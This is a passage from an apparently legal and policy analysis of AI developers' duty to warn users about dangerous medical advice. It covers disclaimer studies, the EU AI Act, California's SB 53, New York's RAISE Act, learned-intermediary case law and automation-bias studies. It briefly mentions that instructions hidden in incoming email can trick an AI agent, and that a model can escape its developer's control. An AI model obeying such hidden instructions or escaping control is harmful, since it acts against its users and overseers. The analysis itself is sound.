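Researchers who count differently get a much more reassuring result. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised seeing a medical professional, and the advice was more urgent when symptoms were more serious. But the study excluded anyone already being treated for the complaint, so its results do not cover a patient who wants to take less of a prescribed drug.

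The way a user asks also seems to matter. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test of questions about low back pain, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a disclaimer in all 25 of its answers to written questions but in none of its answers to questions with images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o gave one in 96.9 percent of its answers. Sharma and colleagues found that by November 2024 the same family of models gave none for mammograms. These results vary too much to support a single disclaimer rate for chatbots in general.

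It is also unclear how much disclaimers help. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which they seemed to have little effect on what people thought or did, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. "I am not a doctor" is a poor legal warning because it names no risk. "See your doctor" at least gives the patient something to do, but someone who believes their seizures are part of recovery may see no reason to hurry.

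A chatbot could warn users better than either. Its one advantage over a printed label is that it can give its warning about withdrawal seizures only to people who ask about a seizure drug, whereas a cologne bottle carries the same words for every buyer. The warning also appears with the answer in the medication-reminder app, unless the app's maker removes it or instructs the model to leave it out.

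The model that writes the dangerous schedule would also have to write the warning, and if it mistakes seizures for recovery, it will probably get both wrong. A developer could reduce this risk by using separate software to recognize questions about seizure drugs and add a fixed warning approved by a doctor.

### The European Union's AI Act

The United States has no general rule requiring developers to publish what they know about misuse, but the European Union and two American states require some disclosures.

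Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. Consulting a general chatbot instead of a doctor seems to fit. But the Act applies this idea mainly to "high-risk" AI systems, such as some medical devices. Makers of these systems must consider such misuse and describe the resulting risks in their instructions.

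The developer of the underlying general-purpose model has a different duty under Article 53. It must give companies that intend to build the model into their own systems documentation that lets them understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, design and size, input and output formats, license, and information about its training data. The list does not include failed safety tests or misuse that the developer has already seen. An app maker could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without this information, but a developer that has supplied every listed item has a fairly good answer. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license need not supply this documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

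The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must also evaluate them, protect them against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". One person's death, or serious harm to one person's health, counts as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. If Bowen Wan had lived in the EU, OpenAI might have had to report the death.

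But it would have reported to officials. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires model developers to disclose little to the public. A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show how they will comply, only encourages them to consider publishing what they document. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties to follow a year later. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta and the two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed. All three publish the weights of their main models, so they are also among the companies least able to see how people use their models.

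Even full documentation cannot cover an app maker's later changes. Williams and colleagues observe that these changes may make a model more dangerous while improving it for a legitimate purpose.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law, Senate Bill 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. The text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires three main kinds of disclosure:

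- Before or when it releases a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way for people to contact the company. A large developer must add a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card that contains this information is enough.
- A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk, and must follow it.
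- A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Some critical safety incidents involve fewer victims. For example, a developer must report an incident in which it loses control of a model and one person is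 injured.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments brought it closer to California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers have less time to report safety incidents than under California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which covers the version Hochul first signed, describes a deadline of 72 hours after identifying an incident and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

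In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul also wrote that when an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This lets the developer report promptly even if it doesn't know what happened inside the other company's product.

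| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models, with the heaviest duties on large companies |
| What they must report | Serious incidents, including one death or serious harm to health | Critical safety incidents, defined narrowly | Safety incidents, in a law aimed at catastrophic harm |
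| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | 72 hours |
| In force | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Enforcement may be difficult. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final version of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

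### Harm below the catastrophic threshold

Most of the deaths that have led to lawsuits against chatbot makers would probably not count as critical safety incidents in California. The cases of Bowen Wan and Adam Raine each involved one death, and neither family alleges that a model escaped anyone's control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight victims, but advice on an ordinary gun is not on the state's list of catastrophic uses. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the RAISE Act as similarly focused on catastrophic harm.

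California's threshold applies to a "single incident," so it excludes harm spread across separate incidents. If a model gave 51 patients the same dangerous tapering schedule and they all died at home in different weeks, the total would exceed the threshold, but no single incident would. General-purpose models are especially likely to cause harm this way because millions of people can ask one model the same question.

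California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that exaggerated its chatbot's safety for people with epilepsy would not violate that rule, but it might violate ordinary consumer protection law, which a state could sue to enforce.

Legislators had reasons to set a high threshold. California's wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and an emergency office could not investigate every bad answer. But developers could inform regulators without reporting each conversation. They could publish yearly figures for common dangerous requests, such as how many people ask for help cutting down on a prescribed drug and how often the model answers them badly in tests. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish a similar annual summary of critical incidents, without names.

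For now, tort law mostly governs ordinary misuse. New York's act does not let injured people sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster. A developer that obeys these statutes can still lose a failure-to-warn case, because under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)*, compliance with a safety statute is evidence in the maker's favor, but a court can still find the product defective.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

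Developers can object that a detailed account of a model's weaknesses shows people how to exploit them. If Anthropic published every request that outside testers used to develop a working cyberattack with Fable 5.1's help, it would be publishing instructions for developing one.

This objection has little force against warnings to ordinary users. A criminal would probably gain little from learning that a chatbot writes unsafe tapering schedules. A developer therefore seldom has to choose between protecting its users and keeping a method secret. The conflict mostly arises when the developer has to tell a deployer, a likely victim or a rival company how an attack works.

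The usual solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Users could learn that a weakness exists, how serious it is and what to do about it. Under a confidentiality agreement, deployers could get enough information to test and protect their own products. Regulators and trusted security researchers could see the method itself.

California's law already lets a developer black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state also exempts incident reports from its public records law.

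A developer can also fix a problem before disclosing it. SecureBio's report on the weak early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra did little to help attackers, because OpenAI had replaced that variant before the public release. Delaying disclosure works less well for open weights, since the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

Companies may overestimate the security risk of disclosure. Eight of the 13 developers in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security. Anthropic also publishes accounts of real attacks. Allison-Hope and Wallace say the accounts are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar attacks.

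Secrecy can also keep people from protecting themselves and their families. Partnership on AI warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favor confidential disclosure. A regulator that learns in confidence about a dangerous pattern can press the developer to fix it, but a parent who never hears about the pattern cannot decide to keep a child off the app because of it. Public safety can justify withholding the wording of a successful attack, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who trust it.

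## When is it enough to warn a professional or a business customer?

A system card is more useful to an app maker than to the patient who uses the app, so a developer may argue that warning the app maker is enough. Other manufacturers make the same argument about their customers, and courts sometimes accept it. Much of the law comes from cases about prescription drugs, where a doctor stands between the company and the patient.

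### The learned-intermediary rule

A manufacturer ordinarily has to warn the people who will use its product, but with a prescription drug it usually has to warn only the doctor. Courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary," a phrase that comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966), decided by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit.

Maxine Cornish took the drug Aralen every day for about four years, until December 1962, and permanently lost much of her sight. Aralen damages the retina in a small percentage of patients. A medical journal first described this damage in October 1959, and Aralen's maker, Sterling, added it to a reference card for doctors the following year. But the jury could have found that doctors seldom looked at those cards, and Sterling did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963.

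Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn of such a rare reaction, citing cases about ordinary shop products, where a label would not help customers who did not know they were allergic. The court replied that a doctor who knows the symptoms can often prevent the injury, especially when it develops slowly. The doctor's role was therefore a reason to require a warning, and Sterling lost. Sterling was liable if it had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, regardless of what the doctors did.

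In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge John Minor Wisdom gave the fuller explanation that later courts quote. A doctor has the expertise to understand a complicated drug, sees the patient and so knows what might make the drug dangerous for that person, and makes the choice by weighing the benefits against the risks. By 2012, the highest courts of at least 35 states had adopted some form of the rule or cited it with approval. The exceptions mostly cover situations where one of Wisdom's reasons no longer holds.

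### A clinic without a doctor

In May 1970, a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of Wyeth's live polio vaccine. No doctor was present. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which left her paralyzed from the waist down. Wyeth had packed a leaflet warning of the danger with every vial. The nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not pass its warnings on to parents. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, had signed a form that released the state from liability but did not mention any risk.

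Wyeth said it had done enough by warning the state health department, which bought the vaccine. The Fifth Circuit disagreed and upheld a verdict of $200,000. Nobody had weighed the risks for Anita in particular, so Wyeth could not rely on a rule meant for cases where a doctor has done so.

Wyeth also said it had not known how the clinic would give the vaccine. But its own expert witness testified that most people received it in mass programs or at county clinics, and that the industry knew this well. Judge Wisdom held that a drug maker's expert knowledge includes how its product reaches people. This extends the rule in *Borel*, which concerned scientific knowledge of the danger. A developer that sells access to its model may likewise have to know how its customers typically use it.

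Wyeth could have warned the families itself or made sure that the health department did. The court took this choice from *Davis*, an earlier polio vaccine case that *Borel* had also relied on. *Davis* required the manufacturer to warn the consumer "or make adequate provision for his being warned" (excerpted in LSU Law's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense*). One way to do that is to write the duty to warn into the contract of sale.

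An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accused the judges in these cases of threatening public health to help a few badly injured plaintiffs. Only 33 people in the United States caught polio in 1970, compared with almost 58,000 in 1952, and a warning that scared parents away from the vaccine could have caused more polio than it prevented. The objection is weaker for a chatbot's advice on changing a prescription, because a patient who distrusts the chatbot can usually ask a doctor or pharmacist.

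### Patients who make the choice themselves

Carole MacDonald was 26 when she started taking Ortho's contraceptive pill in 1973. Three years later, a stroke destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. Ortho had warned of "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal" on the pill dispenser and had mentioned damage to the brain in a booklet, but it hadn't used the word "stroke" in either. A jury found that Ortho had adequately warned her gynecologist but not MacDonald herself.

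In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), the Massachusetts court reinstated the verdict. Justice Ruth Abrams, writing for the court, reasoned that a healthy woman choosing a contraceptive makes much of the decision herself and may see the doctor about it only once a year. Ortho could also reach its users, since federal rules already required it to give them printed information. The court held that the company had to tell users in writing about the nature, gravity and likelihood of side effects, and advise them to ask a doctor about anything that concerned them. Following the federal rules on wording was evidence of care, but it was not conclusive.

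Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that a woman can't get the pill until a doctor has judged it suitable for her, and that nearly every other court had applied the ordinary rule. Most courts still apply it. But the majority's reasons apply better to a chatbot than to the pill, because users decide what to ask it, may use it every day without seeing any professional, and can read a message from the developer on the same screen.

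The New Jersey Supreme Court made a further exception for advertising. *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (O'Hern, 1999) concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm. The plaintiffs alleged that Wyeth had advertised it to women on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars.

O'Hern thought such advertising undercut the reasons for the rule. A company that urges patients to ask for its product can hardly argue that they have no part in the decision, and if it can afford a national campaign, it can't say it has no way to reach them. Drug makers spent $1.3 billion on advertising to consumers in 1998. The court held that companies that market drugs directly to patients must also warn them directly.

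It softened this duty by presuming that a company's warning was adequate if the company followed the FDA's rules on advertising and labeling. The presumption would almost always decide the case unless the company had hidden a danger or kept quiet about one it learned of later. An American chatbot developer has no comparable protection, because no federal agency approves the wording of its warnings.

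Few courts have followed *Perez*. West Virginia's highest court went further in 2007 and rejected the learned-intermediary rule altogether, but the state's legislature restored it in 2016. In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court adopted the rule and refused to make an exception on the facts of the case. Patricia Hamilton had developed a lupus-like illness while taking Remicade, and she claimed that a video from the manufacturer had misled her about the drug's risks. But she saw the video during her first infusion, after she and her doctor had chosen the treatment, and all her doctors knew of the risk. According to *Landmark Texas Supreme Court Decision*, a newsletter from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, she and her husband lost because they had not proved that a different warning to the doctors would have prevented her injury.

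The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Norplant advertisements were meant to get women to ask their doctors for the product, while the Remicade video played no part in Hamilton's choice. The Texas court also did not decide how it would treat intentionally misleading advertising. A developer that promotes its own chatbot to the public is more like Wyeth than like the maker of Remicade, except that people can use a chatbot without a prescription.

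### What the intermediary knows

A company may still be responsible for harm even if the doctor knew of the danger. Justice Sullivan (1973) addressed this problem in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co*, which also involved the overpromotion described in the section on model cards. Phyllis Stevens died after her surgeon, A. J. Beland, prescribed Chloromycetin. Beland testified that he had known of the drug's dangers, so Parke, Davis blamed him.

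The California court answered that the jury didn't have to believe Beland was uninfluenced by the company's promotion when he prescribed the drug. Sales representatives had visited doctors to urge them to use Chloromycetin, without giving a spoken warning, and the company had given away calendars and rulers printed with its name. Sullivan thought this might have influenced Beland without his noticing. If Beland's careless prescription was a foreseeable result of the campaign, Parke, Davis was liable along with him. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises a model as safe to leave unsupervised would struggle to blame a customer for not supervising it.

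In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), Canada's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can rely on a doctor to warn the patient only if the doctor knows nearly as much about the risks as the manufacturer does. Susan Hollis's breast implant had ruptured inside her body. Dow Corning had warned surgeons that implants could rupture during surgery, but not that they could rupture during ordinary life, although it had received reports of unexplained ruptures. Hollis did not have to prove that her surgeon would have passed on a better warning, because otherwise the company could escape liability by arguing that the surgeon would not have passed on a warning the company never gave.

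*Hollis* would be hard for an AI developer to satisfy. Even an app maker that knows a lot about software may have no way to learn what the developer's tests found unless the developer tells it. The developer also keeps testing and monitoring, so a warning that was complete in March could be far out of date by June.

American courts disagree about what the patient has to prove. O'Hern noted that some courts presume a properly warned doctor would not have prescribed the product, while others make the patient prove it. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), which concerned electroconvulsive therapy, the California Supreme Court held that a patient can win even if the doctor would still have recommended the treatment after a stronger warning. The patient must show that the doctor would have relayed that warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

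A manufacturer may also have to warn more than one intermediary. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) concerned a patient who suffered serious complications after a surgeon used a robot to remove his prostate. The robot's maker argued that it had to warn only the surgeon. The Washington Supreme Court held that it also had to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons were qualified to use it. The hospital and the surgeon needed warnings because each made a different decision about the patient's safety.

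### Uses that the label leaves out

American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. This off-label use is the closest medical parallel to the use of a general-purpose model. The manufacturer lists the approved purposes, doctors find others, and the manufacturer eventually learns of them.

In *Proctor v. Davis* (1997), an Illinois appeals court upheld Upjohn's liability to Meyer Proctor, who lost the sight in one eye after a doctor accidentally injected the company's steroid Depo-Medrol into it in 1983. Some eye doctors were injecting the drug close to the eye, a use the FDA had not approved. Upjohn had known about this use and encouraged it, but had not told doctors what it knew about the harm the drug could do inside the eye. Upjohn therefore could not rely on the doctor as a learned intermediary.

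The fact that the label didn't recommend the injections was not a defense. A doctor who reads that a use is unapproved doesn't learn what might go wrong, and many unapproved uses are reasonable. FDA rules reflect this by allowing the agency to require a specific warning about an unapproved use if doctors commonly prescribe the drug that way and the use carries a significant risk.

A developer's statement that its chatbot is no substitute for medical care is like a drug label that lists only the approved uses. If the developer's records show that people ask every day about cutting down on seizure drugs, and its tests show that some of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, *Proctor* suggests that the developer should warn about that specific danger.

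The case for a warning is in some ways stronger than it was for Upjohn. A patient prescribed a drug off-label still has a doctor, while many people ask a chatbot about their medicines without one. Chatbot developers also commonly advertise how many things their products can do, whereas the law limits how drug makers promote unapproved uses. But people use a chatbot in thousands of ways, compared with perhaps a few dozen unapproved uses of a drug. A developer can't describe the particular dangers of each use, so a duty modeled on *Proctor* should cover only the dangers the developer knows about or would find with reasonable care.

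### Business customers

Most of a developer's business customers are not doctors. Whether warning these customers is enough depends mainly on whether the developer could reasonably rely on them to warn the people at risk.

In *Alm v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1986), a cap flew off a soda bottle and hit a man in the eye. Alcoa had made the capping machine, but an independent bottler owned and ran it. Alcoa had no practical way to reach people who bought the soda. The Texas Supreme Court said that Alcoa could meet its duty to warn them by showing that the bottler was adequately trained and warned, understood the danger, and could pass a warning on. There was evidence that Alcoa had not adequately warned the bottler, so having the bottler between it and the customer did not protect it.

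The same court dealt with a better-informed customer in *Humble Sand & Gravel v. Gomez* (2004). A company had sold flint for abrasive blasting, which produces dust that can cause a fatal lung disease. It argued that employers already knew of the danger and should have warned their own workers. The court listed six things to weigh:

- how dangerous the product is;
- what people use it for;
- what form the supplier's warnings took;
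- how reliably the customer would pass information on;
- how great the risk is;
- how heavy a burden it would be to warn every user directly.

The court then ordered a new trial because nobody had shown whether a supplier's warnings could effectively reach the workers doing the blasting. A direct warning is pointless if the workers never see it. This often helps a flint supplier, but it is less helpful to a developer that runs the chat window itself and can warn users there.

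California calls a well-informed business customer a sophisticated intermediary. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a company had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a manufacturer with long experience of the material. William Webb, who had handled Johns-Manville's pipes, later developed mesothelioma. Under the California Supreme Court's test, the supplier must either warn the customer adequately or know that the customer is already aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the customer to warn the product's users.

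Special Electric lost. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but it was unclear whether the company knew that crocidolite, the type Special Electric supplied, was especially so. At least one salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anybody. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a software company knows about a particular model's weaknesses because it knows that chatbots in general make errors.

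The burden of proof also differs. In Texas, a patient who sues a drug maker has to prove that its warning to the doctor was inadequate, but in other industries the defendant has to show that it was reasonable to rely on its customer to warn users. A developer sued over an app may therefore have to produce evidence about that app maker, which the developer is unlikely to have if it never asked who the app maker was or what the app maker was building.

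### Suppliers of component parts

A developer can also argue that its model is only a component part, as the plaintiff alleged of Google's technology in *Garcia*. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes the supplier of a component liable in two situations:

1. The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in building the component into the finished product, this makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

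Otherwise, responsibility stays with the company that designed the finished product, because a supplier can't be expected to check every product that contains its parts.

It is harder to decide when a general-purpose model is itself defective. A patient who received a dangerous tapering schedule would argue that the model could have produced the same schedule in any app. The developer would compare its model to a raw material. The comments to section 5 say that a basic material such as sand can't be defectively designed, so the fault lies with whoever chose it for the wrong job. But unlike a seller of sand, a developer designs its product. It trains the model to answer some questions and refuse others, and can retrain it if the answers are dangerous.

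The second situation depends on how much the developer helped. If its engineers worked with the maker of a medication-reminder app to fine-tune the model and write its standing instructions, the developer probably participated in building the product. Selling access to the model with ordinary technical documents probably doesn't count as participation.

In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when a manufacturer must warn about parts that others add to its product. Companies had sold the Navy pumps, turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly. The Navy added the asbestos later, and sailors became ill. The court held, six to three, that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended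 use, and the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realize this.

The decision applies only to maritime law, and it wouldn't help much in a case where a customer fine-tuned away a model's safeguards, because the model works without that change. The decision would fit an AI agent that can't do its job until the customer connects it to an email account. If the developer knows that instructions hidden in incoming messages can trick the agent, it can't easily treat the email connection as somebody else's product.

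### Conditions for leaving the warning to someone else

No court has combined these cases into a single test, but together they suggest five conditions. A developer has a good argument for leaving a warning to a professional or business customer if:

1. It has told the customer about the specific danger and keeps that information up to date.
2. The customer can understand the danger and judge what it means for the people it serves.
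3. The customer controls how those people use the model, or at least what warnings they see.
4. The customer can reach them in time for a warning to help.
5. The developer has good reason to expect the customer to pass the warning on, and doesn't undermine it with its own marketing.

*Hollis* and *Webb* support the first condition. *Reyes* shows why the next three matter, since the health department knew of the danger but no one in the clinic assessed it for Anita or explained it to her mother. *Webb*, *Perez* and *Stevens* support the fifth. A developer that falls short on one condition may be able to compensate, for instance by warning users directly. But meeting all five would not be a defense to a claim that the developer should have built a safer model.

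### The medication-reminder app

Suppose a small company makes the reminder app, and the developer knows from testing that its model sometimes writes unsafe schedules for coming off seizure drugs.

The developer can easily meet the first condition by sending the app maker a short notice that names the drugs, describes the error and explains how to test for it. A general system card would be much weaker, since the app maker would have to search hundreds of pages for the relevant result, which may not be there. The developer should also state in the notice whether the model behaves less safely through the API than in the developer's own app.

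Whether the app maker can judge the danger depends on who works there. A company with a pharmacist on staff could decide to block all questions about reducing a dose. Two programmers with no medical training may not know why a 25-day schedule is alarming. The developer could ask whether a customer has medical expertise before letting it build a health product, and give more explicit instructions to customers that have none.

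The app maker controls the screen and can show a warning when the patient asks, so it is well placed to pass a warning on, as the bottler in *Alm* might have done. It is much less like a doctor, because nobody at the company reads the patient's question or decides whether the answer suits that patient. The developer should therefore not assume that someone will catch a bad schedule before the patient sees it.

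The fifth condition takes the most work. The developer can require the warning in its contract, as *Davis* suggests, but if nobody checks compliance, the clause is weak evidence that patients will see the warning. Testing every product would be expensive for a developer with thousands of customers, but it could concentrate on health apps and ask each app maker for a screenshot, or ask the finished app a few questions about seizure drugs. If those checks or the developer's own monitoring showed that the app was giving out schedules without a warning, the developer could no longer reasonably rely on the app maker. It could then insist on a correction, block such answers itself or cut off access.

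A developer that did all this would have a strong defense against a claim that it should have warned the patient directly, particularly if it didn't know who the patient was. A developer that sent no specific notice and relied on a line in its terms of use would be in a position closer to Special Electric's.

### A school that gives pupils a chatbot

Suppose a school buys a homework chatbot for its pupils, who take it home on school laptops. The developer runs the chatbot and knows that it sometimes gets facts wrong and that its self-harm safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

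The school is a good intermediary for the first danger. Teachers understand the subjects, see the students' work and can show a class how to check an answer. If the developer explains to them which kinds of question the model often gets wrong, it can reasonably rely on them to warn their students.

The second danger is different because a pupil may be writing to the chatbot alone at midnight. Although the school chose the product, no teacher is there to notice if a conversation about an essay turns into one about suicide. A school counselor would know how to act on a warning, but wouldn't be aware that this pupil needed help.

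A consent form would not solve the problem. Many schools ask parents to sign one before a child uses new software, and a form that mentions only "AI tools" would be like the one Anita Reyes's mother signed. To be useful, the form would have to tell parents, in a language they read, that a child can become attached to the chatbot and that its safeguards can fail in long conversations. A parent could then keep the laptop out of the bedroom. The developer should give the school that wording, because the school can't describe weaknesses it doesn't know about.

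*Taylor* suggests that the developer should consider each decision-maker separately. The school's managers decide whether to buy the chatbot and what hours it runs, so they need the test results before they sign. Teachers and counselors need to know what warning signs to look for. Sending only a sales brochure to the head of the school doesn't prepare any of them.

The developer also controls the chat window, so it has little excuse for leaving the second danger entirely to the school. It can tell pupils directly that the chatbot is a poor source of help in a crisis, and show them a crisis line when they seem to need one. It could also offer to alert a counselor chosen by the school, as long as pupils and parents know about the arrangement and somebody is on duty to read the alerts. A counselor who goes home at four may see a midnight alert too late, so the developer would still need a way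 to help the pupil that night.

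## Should clinicians carry the duty to warn patients about AI?

Courts developed the learned-intermediary rule for doctors, so a developer has its best chance of shifting the duty to warn patients when a doctor stands between them and its model. But a doctor who is an expert in epilepsy may know little about how a particular model fails. Many patients also ask chatbots about their medicines without telling any doctor.

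### Behind the doctor or direct to the patient

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI advice reaches a patient. The AI may work behind a clinician, for example as hospital records software that flags drug interactions or suggests a dose. The clinician decides what to do with the suggestion, so the developer may still be able to rely on the learned-intermediary rule. Alternatively, a chatbot may advise the patient directly. Nobody then does the doctor's job, so the reason for the rule disappears. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the developer then owes its duty to the patient, although it is unsettled whether courts will apply strict liability, negligence or some other theory.

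They also point out that the rule only settles whom a manufacturer must warn. The doctor's duty to pass warnings on comes from malpractice and informed consent law, so a patient can lose a claim against a developer that warned the doctor properly and still win one against the doctor.

The rule may fit AI badly even when a clinician stands between the developer and the patient. It assumes that a doctor is well placed to judge what a product might do to a patient. Charlotte Tschider, a law professor whom Etkin and Joralemon cite, calls doctors the "unlearned intermediaries" of healthcare AI, because they may be unable to see how a system reached its answer. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that when a language model supports a wrong answer with fluent but invented evidence, its developer is better placed to detect the problem than a doctor in a busy clinic.

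The five conditions for leaving a warning to somebody else give different results in three common settings.

| Condition | Diagnostic software built for one task | General-purpose model that a doctor consults | Chatbot that a patient uses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intermediary knows the specific danger | Achievable, since the developer can test that task | Only for the dangers the developer has found and disclosed | There is no intermediary |
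| The intermediary can judge it | Often | Depends on the question | No |
| The intermediary controls the use or the warnings | Yes | Yes, for what reaches the patient | No |
| The intermediary can reach the patient in time | Usually | Usually | Only if the patient mentions the chatbot |
| The developer can reasonably rely on the intermediary | If doctors do catch the errors | If doctors do catch the errors | No |

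A company that sells software for rating mammograms can measure the software's mistakes and tell hospitals which kinds of image it misreads. The developer of a general-purpose model can tell neurologists that the model writes unsafe schedules for coming off seizure drugs, but a neurologist's next question may be about something nobody tested. In both cases, the last condition depends on what doctors do with wrong advice.

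### Do doctors catch a model's mistakes?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group received only correct suggestions, while the other received some into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The average diagnostic score was 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

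These doctors had more training in AI than most, and they could choose whether to use the model. But the study compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that they would have done better without the model.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to the first setting. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

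| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the software's rating was wrong. The researchers made up the ratings, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time. Doctors might do better with a more accurate product, or they might be even less suspicious of its remaining errors.

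Doctors also seem to defer to AI most when they most need to check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were unaided. In other work it covers, non-specialists and junior trainees were more likely to agree with a wrong answer, and people deferred more when an answer was harder to verify. A family doctor who asks a model about an unfamiliar seizure drug is therefore a weaker safeguard against a wrong answer than a neurologist, who has less reason to ask.

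Showing doctors a model's reasoning may not protect them from its biased answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors tried to diagnose blood disorders, then tried again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. The study is weak evidence of the effect's size because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to almost 6,000.

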